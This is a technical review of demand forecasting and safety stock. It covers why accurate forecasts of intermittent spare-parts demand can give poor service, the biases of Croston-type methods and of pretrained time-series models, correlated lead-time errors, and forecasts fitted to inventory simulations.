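ADIDA adds months together into longer blocks, forecasts the next block's total and spreads it evenly over the months. It ranked 37th of 38 methods on MASE, yet it completed 91% of orders to TimesFM's 54%, while holding four times as much stock. Only six methods met the target, and they held between 1.2 and 1.5 times the naive forecast's stock. The weighted moving average, which had the lowest MASE and is most like what the planners already use, met the 80% level for 12% of fleets.

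Chin and colleagues found that the most accurate averaging window got shorter as zeros became more common, from four months for parts with few zeros to one month for parts with more than 80% zeros. A one-month average for a part that rarely sells is usually zero. That forecast is right in most months, which explains the moving average's low error, but it leaves only the safety stock on the shelf.

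### Errors in months without demand

Suppose customers order a part once a year, 12 units at a time. The table compares three constant forecasts and leaves out safety stock.

| Forecast per month | Error in the 11 quiet months | Error in the month of the order | Total error | Stock level for seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 22 | 7 |
| 2 | 22 | 10 | 32 | 14 |

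The forecast of 2 is twice the average demand and has the largest total error, but it is the only one that puts 12 units in stock before the order arrives. Nearly all of its extra error comes from quiet months, when forecasting too high hurts the accuracy score but builds the stock for the next order.

The same pattern appears in the real data. Months without demand accounted for 53% to 54% of the absolute error for Croston's method and SBA, compared with about 26% for the naive forecast. Over a year, Croston's method forecast too high for 86% of parts. TimesFM forecast too high for about half of them, but its forecasts averaged 8.3 units too low, so it must have fallen far short on many of the others.

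Raising the stock level can reduce the number of orders completed. In the replay, an incomplete order takes nothing from stock, so a higher level may let one large order through and leave too little for several smaller ones. Moirai over-forecast about as much as Croston's method and held almost as much stock, but it completed 72% of orders, compared with 86% for Croston's method, probably because it held too much of the wrong parts.

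### Why Croston-type methods forecast high

Simple smoothing gives recent months the most weight, so its forecast for an intermittent item jumps after a sale and then falls until the next one. Planners usually reorder just after a sale has emptied the shelf, as the textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* points out, so they order when the forecast is highest. Croston's method avoids this by updating its smoothed estimates of order size and the interval between orders only when an order arrives.

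Dividing the order size by the interval between orders makes the forecast too high on average. In *On the bias of intermittent demand estimates*, Syntetos and Boylan traced this error to Croston's derivation. Suppose orders are always 12 units and come after either two or six months, equally often. The average interval is four months, so true demand is 3 units a month. A forecaster who used only the latest interval would forecast 12/2 = 6 half the time and 12/6 = 2 the other half, which averages 4. Short intervals raise the forecast more than long ones lower it. *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes* (2020) gives the general result that the expected value of one over the estimated interval is not one over its expected value.

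Smoothing over many intervals shrinks the error. The Syntetos–Boylan approximation (SBA) removes most of the remaining error by multiplying the forecast by $1-\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the smoothing weight for the intervals. With weights of 0.1 to 0.2, that lowers the forecast by 5% to 10%. *On the bias of Croston's forecasting method* finds that this correction can leave a negative bias larger than the positive bias it replaced.

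The division accounts for only a small part of the over-forecasting in the spare-parts data. Croston's method was 8.9 units a year too high per part, and SBA was still 7.3 too high. Both methods also over-forecast because they don't change the forecast while no orders arrive. If a part that averaged 3 units a month stops selling, its forecast stays at 3 indefinitely. *Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing* (2013) warns that this may go unnoticed in a system that handles thousands of items automatically.

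The Teunter-Syntetos-Babai method (TSB) avoids this by smoothing the probability of demand instead of the interval between demands, and updating it every month. With a smoothing weight of 0.2, a year without orders reduces a forecast of 3 units a month to about 0.2. In the spare-parts data, TSB's forecast was 4.5 units too high, about half as much as Croston's. That fits the idea that parts which had slowed or stopped selling caused much of the rest, though Chin and colleagues did not test it.

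If so, part of Croston's advantage on service comes with stock of parts that customers no longer want. The order replay doesn't count the cost of that stock, which the company may eventually have to scrap.

### Why pretrained models often forecast low

Many time-series foundation models publish the median as their forecast, which is zero for an item with demand in fewer than half of all months. The forecast is zero whether the chance of demand is 1% or 49%. In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested twelve foundation models, seven of which publish a median, on five datasets that are mostly zeros, including Walmart and Favorita sales. On four of the five datasets, the seven median forecasts stayed practically at zero for all 64 periods in 11% to 54% of test windows, although every window contained some demand. The other five models did this in at most 2% of windows.

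*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) shows the size of the effect most clearly. It tests TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, on demand simulated for the study, so no model could have seen the data in training. Orders arrived in 30% of periods and averaged five units. The table shows ranges over four lengths of history. RMSSE is the squared-error counterpart of MASE, and bias is in the same scaled units as MASE.

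| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, average of its nine quantiles | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Average of past demand | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The zero forecast had the lowest MASE, with the TimesFM-3 median just behind. Judging by the bias, the median forecasts added up to only about a tenth of actual demand. Four other foundation models, including Chronos-2, gave similar results. Averaging the nine quantiles removed nearly all the bias without retraining but raised the MASE by about a third. A planner choosing between the median and the average by MASE would therefore pick the median, even though the average is the forecast that could keep customers supplied.

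Even when scored on the full set of quantiles, TimesFM-3 had a slightly higher pinball loss than the quantiles of past demand at every length of history. Ebrahim and colleagues note that demand in their simulation was independent from period to period, which suits simple summaries of the past. TimesFM-3's licence also forbids commercial use.

Little other evidence exists on pretrained models for intermittent demand. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on more than 40,000 intermittent series and found that a small neural network trained on the data was the most accurate, but it left pretrained models to future research.

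### Three datasets, three different answers

Chin and colleagues repeated the comparison on two public datasets, one of spare parts from the Royal Air Force (RAF) and one of monthly sales of 250 products from the M5 competition. The table reports service as the fill proxy, which is the share of months with demand in which stock covered all of that demand.

| Dataset | Months with no demand | Variation in order size (squared coefficient of variation) | Correlation of accuracy with service |
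|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial spare parts | 70% | 2.46 | −0.58 |
| RAF spare parts | 90% | 0.63 | −0.17 |
| M5 retail | 33% | 0.22 | +0.36 |

Accuracy was a poor guide for the industrial parts and a modestly useful one for retail. For the RAF parts it gave no detectable guidance, because the correlation across the 38 methods was weaker than the roughly 0.32, in either direction, needed to stand out from chance. Only about 5% of months in the last year of the retail data had no demand, so over-forecasting in those months hardly affected the accuracy ranking.

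The share of zeros doesn't explain the whole contrast, because the RAF parts have more zeros than the industrial ones and a weaker reversal. Chin and colleagues also picked industrial parts that resembled the RAF parts, and the correlation was still between −0.42 and −0.47.

They attribute the weaker RAF result to a rough balance between models that forecast low and models that forecast high. On the RAF data, the foundation models forecast 7.2 to 7.7 units too low and Croston-type methods 2 to 8 units too high, but the figures for the industrial parts are much the same. Variation in order size could also explain the weaker result, because a forecast near the average leaves a planner furthest short when an unusually large order arrives. Nobody has tested this explanation yet.

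The reversal gets stronger with lead time. On the industrial orders, the correlation went from −0.47 to −0.61 as Chin and colleagues lengthened the horizon from one month to twelve. This fits the order-up-to calculation, which multiplies a forecast's bias by the number of months it covers.

### Raising a low forecast

To isolate the effect of bias, Chin and colleagues took one model, TimesFM, and multiplied all its forecasts for 500 parts by the same number without changing the estimated error spread. Comparing 38 methods can't isolate this effect because the methods differ in many other ways.

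- Unscaled, the MASE was 0.945 and the fill proxy 63.6%.
- The lowest MASE, 0.859, came from multiplying by 0.75. The fill proxy fell to 58.5%.
- Multiplying by about 1.39 removed nearly all the bias. The fill proxy rose to 67.7%, and the stock was worth 1.76 times as much as without scaling.

The most accurate setting therefore gave worse service than the nearly unbiased one, with nothing else changed. But scaling forecasts adds a lot of stock for a small gain in service. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 1.39 increased the fill proxy by four percentage points and stock by 76%. Over the whole range of multipliers, from 0.5 to 2, service rose from 52% to 72% while stock grew about tenfold. A multiplier does nothing for a part with a forecast of zero and adds the most stock to parts whose forecasts are already high. Chin and colleagues also calculated the 1.39 from the demand they were testing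 on, so a company would have to estimate it from earlier data.

A change inside Chronos-2 worked much better. Like most such models, Chronos-2 rescales each history before forecasting so that fast and slow sellers are on a similar scale. It subtracts the history's average, divides by the standard deviation and then applies a log-like function to reduce the effect of outliers (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025, *Chronos-2*). It reverses these steps to convert its output back into units.

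Chin and colleagues calculated the average and standard deviation from only the months with demand, instead of from all months. For example, if a part's last ten months contain seven zeros and orders of 4, 6 and 8 units, their method uses only the 4, 6 and 8. This example leaves out the log-like step.

| | Original scale | Changed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1.8 units | 6 units |
| Standard deviation | 2.9 units | 1.6 units |
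| A month with no demand becomes | −0.6 | −3.7 |
| A month with 6 units becomes | +1.5 | 0 |
| An output of 0 converts back to | 1.8 units | 6 units |

Forecasts would rise steeply if the model's output stayed the same, but they rise less in practice because the input also changes, and months without demand now look like deep drops. Across the industrial parts, the average in months with demand was typically five times the overall average, but the mean forecast for the lead time rose only from 6.5 to 8.9 units.

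The change raised the MASE from 0.831 to 0.948, probably because Amazon trained the model on the original scale. The bias over six months shrank from −2.52 units to −0.10, and the fill proxy at a 90% target rose from 77.5% to 92.0%. On the RAF parts, the fill proxy rose from 60.7% to 77.8%. Retraining helped much less. Chin and colleagues tried 31 ways of fine-tuning Chronos-2 on the parts data, and none made it more accurate.

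The share of orders filled completely rose only from 54% to 63%, the same as for the naive forecast, and the share of fleets reaching 80% rose from 5% to 15%. Much of the gap between 92% and 63% is because an order counts as complete only if every part in it is available. If each part is available 92% of the time, a six-part order is complete only about 61% of the time (0.92^6). The fill proxy also counts parts that nobody ordered as fully served.

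The low forecasts may come from publishing the median rather than from the rescaling. If so, averaging the model's quantiles might correct them without changing the scale, as it did for TimesFM-3. The published comparison for Chronos-2 doesn't include averaging. It does include using the 90% quantile as the forecast, which gave a fill proxy of 94.6% but a MASE of 3.6.

### Do the better methods simply hold more stock?

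An obvious objection to the main result is that any method can complete more orders by holding more stock. Among the eleven methods in the stock table, the rank correlation between stock held and orders completed is 0.94. On this view, the study shows only that more stock improves service, and a planner could get the same result from an accurate forecast with a larger safety factor.

Chin and colleagues tested this by giving each method its own safety factor. When each method used the factor that minimised its cost, the correlation between accuracy and complete orders weakened from −0.555 to −0.28 (p = 0.09). When each used the factor that gave it the best service, the correlation was −0.38 (p = 0.02). By a standard approximation, the 95% range for the −0.28 correlation is about −0.55 to +0.05, so it is compatible with no relationship. The true uncertainty is larger because some of the 38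 methods are near-copies of each other, which makes the effective sample smaller than 38.

A good part of the reversal therefore comes from using one safety factor for forecasts with different biases, so the data don't support the claim that accuracy itself harms service. Accuracy still didn't help in choosing a method for these parts, because the correlation was never positive, even after tuning.

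Raising the safety factor also did not make up for the lowest forecasts. At the highest setting tested, TimesFM and the weighted moving average completed only 57% to 63% of orders, while the methods that forecast high reached 97% to 98%. This may be because safety stock depends on each method's own estimate of its error spread. If a method forecasts 0.1 units a month with a spread of 0.3, the order-up-to level is 2.0 units with a safety factor of 1.64 and 3.1 with a factor of 3, so neither level is enough to fill an order for five units.

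Methods that hold similar amounts of stock can still complete different shares of orders. The weighted moving average had a lower MASE than the naive forecast and held 0.96 times as much stock, but it completed 56% of orders, compared with 63% for the naive forecast. In another test, on Chronos-2, Chin and colleagues forecast the chance of an order and its size separately, and used a high quantile for the size. The average lead-time forecast was 18.2 units, about twice that of the rescaled model, but the fill proxy was lower, at 88.1% compared with 92.4%.

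A cleaner test is to hold service equal and compare how much stock each method needs. Solis did this in *Better Statistical Forecast Accuracy Does Not Always Lead to Better Inventory Control* (2015), using 24 items with highly irregular demand from an electronics distributor in Mexico. In earlier work on the same items, a neural network and a weighted moving average had been more accurate than SBA. For each item, Solis searched for the safety factor that gave each method a 95% fill rate. The neural network needed more stock than SBA for 19 of the 24 items, and 8% more on average. The weighted moving average needed 58% more on average, but two extreme items inflate that figure, and the median is 29%.

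With a 90% fill rate and a different split of the data, the neural network still needed about 7% more stock than SBA, but it needed the least of the four methods for 10 of the 24 items. The study is small and replays a single stretch of history, but it shows that a more accurate method can need more stock for the same service. The objection doesn't account for this. *Comparing spare parts demand forecasting methods* (Hasani, 2023), a master's thesis with eight datasets, also found that the most accurate method overall, quantile regression, was not the best on inventory. A method that resamples past demand to estimate the possible totals over the lead time did better.

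Over-forecasting also looks worse when methods are compared at equal service. Solis describes an earlier simulation by Eaves and Kingsman on 18,750 RAF parts, in which every method had to meet all demand. SBA needed the least stock of the five methods, which included Croston's original, a method that forecasts higher. In the replay with one shared safety factor, Croston's method completed slightly more orders than SBA because it held about 4% more stock. Its higher forecasts raised service there, but the same service was possible with less stock.

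## Why can equally accurate models need different amounts of safety stock?

In Solis's test, a neural network that was more accurate than SBA needed 8% more stock to reach the same fill rate. Bias can cause a gap like this, but two unbiased models with the same MASE can also need different amounts of stock. Stock has to cover the error in total demand over the protection period, which is larger when a model's errors add up from week to week than when they cancel. MASE averages the size of each period's error, so it is the same in both cases.

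Suppose several unbiased models forecast weekly demand for the same item, and each has a weekly error spread of 10 units. If the errors follow the normal distribution, all the models have an MAE of about 8, and so the same MASE. The protection period is four weeks, and the planner wants a 95% chance of getting through it without a stockout. If $e_i$ is the error for week $i$ and a single forecast covers all $H$ weeks, then

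$$\text{Var}(e_1+\dots+e_H)=\sum_{i=1}^{H}\text{Var}(e_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(e_i,e_j)$$

The first sum is 4 × 100 = 400 for every model. The second depends on how errors in different weeks relate to each other. If neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5, which fades to 0.25 two weeks apart and 0.125 three weeks apart, the covariances are as follows:

- three pairs of neighbouring weeks at 50 each;
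- two pairs two weeks apart at 25 each;
- one pair three weeks apart at 12.5.

These add up to 212.5, and doubling that gives 425. The total variance is therefore 825, so the standard deviation is 28.7 units. The safety stock is 1.645 times the standard deviation.

| Errors within the four weeks | Spread of the total error | Safety stock for 95% | Service achieved with 33 units |
|---|---|---|---|
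| Tend to alternate (correlation −0.5, 0.25, −0.125) | 13.2 | 22 | 99% |
| Independent | 20 | 33 | 95% |
| Partly persistent (0.5, 0.25, 0.125) | 28.7 | 47 | 87% |
| Fully persistent | 40 | 66 | 79% |

A model with fully persistent errors misses by the same amount in all four weeks of a protection period, but the amount varies between periods and averages zero, so the model is unbiased. If the item sells 50 units a week, this model needs 9.2 days of safety stock, compared with 4.6 days for the model with independent errors. A planner who assumes independence holds 33 units for every model, so the persistent model misses its service target because it has too little stock.

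Adding up weekly 95% quantile forecasts would also give 66 units of safety stock, which is the right amount only if the errors are fully persistent.

### Errors that persist when demand is steady

Errors within a protection period are correlated even if demand in one week has nothing to do with demand in the next. The cause is the uncertainty of the forecast itself. Prak and colleagues split each error into two parts: the random movement of demand around its true average, and the forecaster's miss in estimating that average. The miss is the same for every week the forecast covers, so over $L$ weeks it counts $L$ times and its variance counts $L^2$ times:

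$$\text{variance of the total error} = L\sigma^2 + L^2\,\text{Var}(\hat{Y})$$

$\sigma$ is the spread of weekly demand and $\hat{Y}$ is the estimated average. The textbook method multiplies the variance of one week's error by $L$, which gives $L\sigma^2 + L\,\text{Var}(\hat{Y})$.

For example, suppose weekly demand has a standard deviation of 10 and the forecast is the average of the last eight weeks, so Var(Ŷ) is 100/8 = 12.5. Over four weeks, the textbook variance of the forecast error is 450, but the true variance is 600 because the errors of any two weeks have a correlation of 0.11, and there are six such pairs. Safety stock should therefore be 15% higher than the textbook variance implies. A planner who uses the textbook variance and aims for a 5% chance of a stockout gets about 8%.

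A longer history reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Prak and colleagues found that a planner who averages a full year of weekly data, with no change in demand, still has about 20% more stockouts than intended. The planner also has to estimate the spread of demand, so Prak and colleagues replace the normal safety factor with one from Student's t distribution. With 12 observations and a 95% target, the factor rises from 1.645 to 1.796, which adds another 9% to the safety stock.

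The errors that matter are those a single forecast makes over several weeks ahead. Checking whether successive one-week-ahead errors look independent doesn't reveal the problem. In the eight-week example, the one-week-ahead errors are almost uncorrelated because the forecaster updates the average every week.

The gap is much larger when demand drifts. In a random walk, each week's demand equals last week's plus a random change, so the best possible forecast for every future week is the latest week's demand. If the weekly changes have a standard deviation of 10, one-week-ahead errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, but the total error over four weeks has a standard deviation of 54.8. A planner who assumes a four-week standard deviation of 20 and holds 33 units of safety stock avoids a stockout only 73% of the time.

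### Three ways to estimate the spread

Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan (2021), in *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*, compared three ways of estimating the spread of the total error:

- **Textbook:** multiply the variance of one-week-ahead errors by the number of weeks. For the random walk, this gives a spread of 20.
- **Sum of variances:** measure the variance separately for errors one week ahead, two weeks ahead and so on, then add them up. This allows for forecasts getting worse with distance, but still ignores the correlations. It gives 31.6.
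- **Cumulative:** for each past forecast, add up the errors over the whole period and measure the spread of those totals. This gives the right answer, 54.8.

The simulation used 500 series for each combination of demand pattern and noise level, with an order-up-to policy and lost sales. The table shows the cycle service level for a 95% target and a protection period of six periods.

| Demand and forecasting model | Textbook | Sum of variances | Cumulative |
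|---|---|---|---|
| Stable average, correct model known | 89% | 91% | 96% |
| Stable average, wrong model | 87% | 88% | 96% |
| Drifting demand, correct model known | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Drifting demand, wrong model | 71% | 73% | 89% |

When demand drifts, the cumulative method misses the target by six points and the textbook method misses it by 18 to 24. Saoud and colleagues also tested the methods on 111 daily series of dairy and cheese sales from the American grocer Dominick's. The cumulative method came closest to the 95% target but tended to overshoot the 85% target.

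None of the three methods produced a clearly better trade-off curve between stock and lost sales. The cumulative method held more stock and lost fewer sales, which put it at a different point on roughly the same curve. Its benefit is that it achieves service closer to the target, which also makes comparisons between forecasting models fairer.

*Forecasting of lead-time demand variance* (Babai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) accounts for supplier delays by letting the lead time vary. The classical approach, which adds up the variances for separate periods, often led to higher costs and lower service when periods of high demand tended to follow one another. It was accurate mainly when high and low periods tended to alternate.

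### Fitting errors, changing spread and heavy tails

A planner also underestimates the spread of forecast errors when measuring it on the data used to fit the model, because fitting makes those errors small. If the fitting errors have a spread of 7 and errors on new data have a spread of 10, the planner holds 23 units instead of 33 and achieves a service level of about 87.5%. A flexible model that nearly memorises its history gets the least safety stock, even if its MASE on new data equals that of a simpler model. Saoud and colleagues therefore measured the spread on data not used to fit the model.

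Safety stock based on a single spread can also be too high in some periods and too low in others, even when the spread is correct on average. Suppose the total error over a protection period has a spread of 10 in four periods out of five, and 30 in the fifth, which has a promotion. The pooled spread is 16.1, which gives 27 units of safety stock. Service averages 96%, above the target. But the item avoids a stockout in only 81% of promotions, and in quiet periods it holds 27 units when 16 would be enough.

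Heavy-tailed forecast errors, in which very large errors occur more often than under a normal distribution, matter most for companies with very high targets. Two models can have the same mean absolute error over the protection period, say 16 units, while one has normal errors and the other has errors that follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. They need almost the same safety stock for a 95% target, 33 and 34 units, but 47 and 66 units for a 99% target. Given the correct standard deviation of the heavy-tailed errors (25 units), the normal formula sets 41 units at 95%, which is too many, and 58 at 99%, which is too few.

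### Which past errors still count

Two 2026 studies tested safety stock under such errors, using data from the same unnamed maker of fast-moving consumer goods. They set safety stock from 2021–2024 weekly forecasts for 153 items, then simulated 2025. The company targeted a 98% fill rate, and its factories needed four weeks' notice to change production.

*Beyond recency and magnitude* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, July 2026) examines which past forecast errors to use to set safety stock. Estimating a 98% service level to within two percentage points takes about 188 replenishment cycles, or three to four years of data. But the forecasts at the company studied had improved over that time. For 61% of items, the errors had become both less biased and less spread out, so using old errors overstated the current risk.

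The LOWDII method leaves out one past error at a time and measures how much the distribution of errors shifts. It discards an error only if its effect is far larger than is usual for that item, so it drops an isolated extreme error but keeps extreme errors that recur. The safety stock is then the safety factor times the spread of the remaining cumulative errors. The table compares LOWDII, which achieved a fill rate of 98.1%, with five other ways of using the history.

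| Alternative error history | Stock saved by LOWDII | Fill rate of the alternative, compared with LOWDII |
|---|---|---|
| Four years, slowly fading weights | 22.6% | +0.1 points |
| Four years, all errors | 19.0% | +0.9 points |
| Four years, quickly fading weights | 17.5% | +0.8 points |
| Four years, standard outlier rule | 5.1% | +0.3 points |
| Latest year only (the company's method) | 0.2% | +0.2 points |

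The alternatives held more stock than LOWDII but also gave slightly better service. Using all four years of errors cut unmet demand from about 1.9% to 1.0%, which explains part of the extra stock. LOWDII's clearest advantage is over the slowly fading weights, because it held 22.6% less stock and its service was only 0.1 points lower.

LOWDII did not differ significantly from the company's own method on any measure. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues argue that a single year is a fragile basis and that its good result may not last. That is reasonable, but one test year can't show it. The lead author works for the company.

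### Correcting for several problems at once

In October the same three researchers published *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors* (2026), which measured how often the textbook assumptions fail. Weekly errors had strong positive correlation for 50.3% of the items, and the average correlation from one week to the next in that group was 0.35. The spread of the errors depended on the size of the forecast for 47.1% of the items, and a test rejected the assumption of normally distributed errors for 30.7%.

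Their method calculates safety stock in four steps.

1. Add up the errors over a four-week window, using the forecast that was available when the planner made the production decision. The window runs from four to seven weeks ahead. This doesn't quite match their simulation, where each decision depends on forecasts for the coming five weeks.
2. Fit a distribution to those totals for each item, without assuming that the average error is zero. The best fit was a beta distribution, which can be lopsided, for 48.4% of items and a normal distribution for 45.1%.
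3. Widen or narrow the distribution according to the size of the current forecast.
4. Find the safety stock $S$ at which the expected shortage per production lot is 2% of the lot:

$$E[\max(X-S,\,0)] = (1-0.98)\,Q$$

Here $X$ is the amount by which total demand exceeds the forecast, and $Q$ is the smallest lot the factory makes. A fill-rate target makes the relative effect of correlation even larger. In the four-week example at the start of this section, with a lot of 200 units, $S$ is about 10 units if the errors are independent, 21 if they are partly persistent and 36 if they are fully persistent.

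The baseline was the company's current formula, which multiplies the weekly spread by the square root of the lead time and converts the result into days of forecast demand. The simulation included minimum lot sizes and shared production capacity.

| Measure | New method | Company's method |
|---|---|---|
| Average stock, units | 259,334 | 287,704 |
| Average peak stock, units | 296,682 | 366,747 |
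| Fill rate | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| Weeks without a stockout | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| Average stockout duration, days | 1.83 | 2.34 |

The new method held 9.9% less stock and had a higher fill rate, but neither method reached 98%. Two fast-selling items accounted for about 35% of the shortages because the company ran promotions that its forecasts had not included. Without those two items, the new method reached 98.2%. No calculation based on past errors could have covered these promotions, because the company had not run that kind before.

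The service result is weaker when every item counts equally. The average fill rate was then 0.3 points lower than under the company's method, though this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also left out 65 of the 218 items sold that year because they had too little history, very large over-forecasts, or a calculated safety stock of more than a month's sales. These items made up only about 4% of production volume, but they include the ones for which safety stock is hardest to set.

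It is also unclear which steps helped. Filtering the error history with LOWDII cut stock by 7.0% on its own, but the researchers did not test the first step separately. Adjusting the spread to the size of the forecast had no significant effect on average, although it seemed to improve service where the spread depended most on volume.

### How often and how long customers go without

Both studies also track the share of weeks without a stockout and the average duration of stockouts, because a fill rate measures neither. If customers ask for 100 units a week, a company with a 98% fill rate could be two units short every week, or it could supply nothing for one week and meet almost all demand for the rest of the year.

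Customers may see the first pattern as constant unreliability and order extra as a precaution, which makes a small supply problem worse. The second pattern can ruin a promotion that the manufacturer and the retailer have both paid for. In severe cases the retailer may stop selling the product.

Large production lots make long stockouts more likely. If an item sells four units a week and is produced in lots of 1,000, the 2% shortage allowance is 20 units, or five weeks of demand. In the October study, the researchers limited the allowed shortage to one week of forecast demand. The limit changed the safety stock in only 2.65% of cases and did not significantly shorten the average stockout.

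### What to report beside MASE

A forecaster can calculate most of the missing information from the same test forecasts that produce the MASE. For each past order date, the calculation takes the forecast available on that day and subtracts actual demand over the protection period from the forecast total. Four statistics of these totals are useful:

- **Bias:** the average total error. This shows how many units the model adds to or removes from stock before any safety stock.
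- **Spread:** the standard deviation of the total errors around that average, which sets the safety stock.
- **Persistence ratio:** the spread divided by what independent weekly errors would give. It is 1.0, 1.44 and 2.0 for the independent, partly persistent and fully persistent models in the first example.
- **Coverage:** the share of protection periods in which the planned stock would have covered demand, for all periods and for promotions separately.

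Safety stock calculations need separate figures for bias and spread, which root mean squared error combines. If a model forecasts 20 units too high on average over the protection period, and its errors have a standard deviation of 20 units, its root mean squared error is 28.3 units. A planner who uses 28.3 as the standard deviation, aiming for a 95% chance of avoiding a stockout, holds 47 units of safety stock on top of a forecast that is already 20 units too high. Meeting that target takes only 13 units above the forecast.

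These statistics need more data than MASE does. Three years of weekly history contain about 150 four-week totals, but only 39 that don't overlap, so a company has to check coverage, as it would a high quantile, across many similar items. Saoud and colleagues warn that with very short histories, such as those of new products, the estimation error can outweigh the benefit of using cumulative errors. To estimate the spread of an item's cumulative errors, a company can pool the persistence ratio across similar items, then multiply it by that item's weekly spread and the square root of the number of weeks.

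## Should the forecast lean high, or should the stocking rule make the correction?

Safety stock calculated from past errors adds a margin to an unchanged forecast. A company can instead build the margin into the forecast, either by raising it or by fitting the model to inventory results. In a two-step method, a model forecasts demand and a separate rule turns the forecast into an order. In an integrated method, the cost of the order influences the forecast. According to *ORPR* (2025), a study of machine learning for inventory, most companies use two steps.

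For a single item, both approaches can lead to the same order. The spare part in the first section has a forecast of ten units a month over seven months, and adding 14 units of safety stock gives an order-up-to level of 84. A forecast of 12 a month gives the same level with no safety stock. The dispute is about the company's other uses of the higher forecast.

### The case for an unbiased forecast

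The most immediate risk is that someone adds the usual safety stock to a forecast that already contains a margin.

| Forecast per month | Safety stock | Order-up-to level | Chance of no shortage in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 84 | about 90% |
| 12 | 0 | 84 | about 90% |
| 12 | 14 | 98 | over 99% |

The company in the last row wanted 90% service and holds twice the margin it needs. Nothing in its system looks wrong, because the safety factor is still 1.28 and the formula is correct. If the supplier adds its own buffer to the forecast of 12, the supply chain holds a third margin.

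A margin built into the forecast also fits only one lead time. If the supplier cuts delivery from six months to two, the protection period falls to three months. The forecast of 12 then gives a level of 36, 6 units above expected demand, but the formula gives a margin of 9. The chance of avoiding a shortage drops to about 81% because the built-in margin shrinks in proportion to the number of months, while the spread of independent errors shrinks only with the square root.

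Other departments use the forecast too. If it is 12 a month when sales of 10 are likely, finance would budget for 144 sales a year instead of 120, and the factory would reserve capacity for 24 more parts than are likely to sell. If the margin added to the forecast depends on the service target, the forecast also changes whenever managers change the target. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) describes how changes in a forecast force planners to revise supply plans, a problem planners call system nervousness. In its example, a seller pays more per unit to increase an order late and pays a cancellation penalty to reduce it.

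Keeping the forecast separate from the stocking rule also makes the system easier to check. Szabłowski (2026), in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*, describes the winning entry in the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, which was scored on stock costs instead of forecast error. Contestants placed weekly orders for 599 combinations of grocery product and store over six rounds, with a two-week lead time. Each lost sale cost 1 and each unit left at the end of a week cost 0.2. Szabłowski forecast the next three weeks of demand with one model for all the series, ignoring sales from weeks when the product was out of stock. A separate rule then projected the stock at delivery and set a target level that weighed shortages against holding costs. He argues that this separation makes it possible to tell whether a poor result comes from the forecast or from the ordering rule. The win shows that a two-step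 method can compete when entries are scored only on cost, but one six-round contest doesn't prove that it is better.

Improving the rule may also save more than improving the forecast. Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023) found on the M5 retail data that more accurate forecasts generally lowered inventory costs, but that optimising the stocking policy could lower them further (*Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*).

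### Fitting a forecast to a stock simulation

The argument for integrating the forecast with the stocking rule is that minimising forecast error is not quite the planner's goal. *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023) adds that errors in the forecast and the stocking rule can compound. It trains forecasting models through a simulated order-up-to policy.

Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, had already done this with a much simpler model. They used 173 weeks of sales for 229 cleaning and hygiene products from a British manufacturer, and kept the last 52 weeks for testing. The model was simple smoothing, whose two settings are the weight $\alpha$ on the latest week and the starting level. They chose the settings for each product as follows.

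1. Start with trial values for the two settings and calculate the forecasts for the training weeks.
2. Turn each forecast into an order-up-to level, with the safety factor for the service target.
3. Simulate the stock over the training weeks, treating unmet demand as lost, and record the share of weeks without a stockout, $\hat p$.
4. Score the settings by $(p-\hat p)^2$, where $p$ is the service target.
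5. Try new settings and repeat until the score stops improving.

The researchers repeated the whole procedure each week of the test year as new sales came in. They compared it with four conventional ways of fitting the same model, all based on squared error. The table shows the results relative to the standard fit, which minimises the squared error of one-week-ahead forecasts and is set to 1.00 on every measure.

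| Lead time | Service target | Weekly error | Error in lead-time total | Size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 90% | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.68 |
| 3 weeks | 95% | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| 3 weeks | 99% | 1.06 | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| 5 weeks | 90% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| 5 weeks | 95% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| 5 weeks | 99% | 1.02 | 1.09 | 0.47 |

The simulation-based fit was less accurate on both error measures but had much less bias. It also came closest to the service targets and had the best trade-off curves, with the clearest advantage at the five-week lead time. Kourentzes and colleagues report a loss of accuracy of up to 9%, although the lead-time error rose by 16% in one case.

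These results support fitting models to inventory outcomes, but they don't support forecasting high. The fitted forecasts were less biased than the conventional ones, probably because a persistently high forecast overshoots the service target, a persistently low one undershoots it, and the scoring rule penalises both.

For one product, minimising squared error gave a weight of 0.033 on the latest week, while the stock simulation gave 0.356. After a lasting change in demand, the forecast takes about 21 weeks to close half the gap to the new level with the first weight, and less than two weeks with the second.

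The weight also changes the safety stock. Kourentzes and colleagues calculated the variance of the lead-time error from the one-week error variance $\sigma^2$ and the lead time $L$:

$$V_L=\sigma^2L\left[1+\alpha(L-1)+\tfrac{1}{6}\alpha^2(L-1)(2L-1)\right]$$

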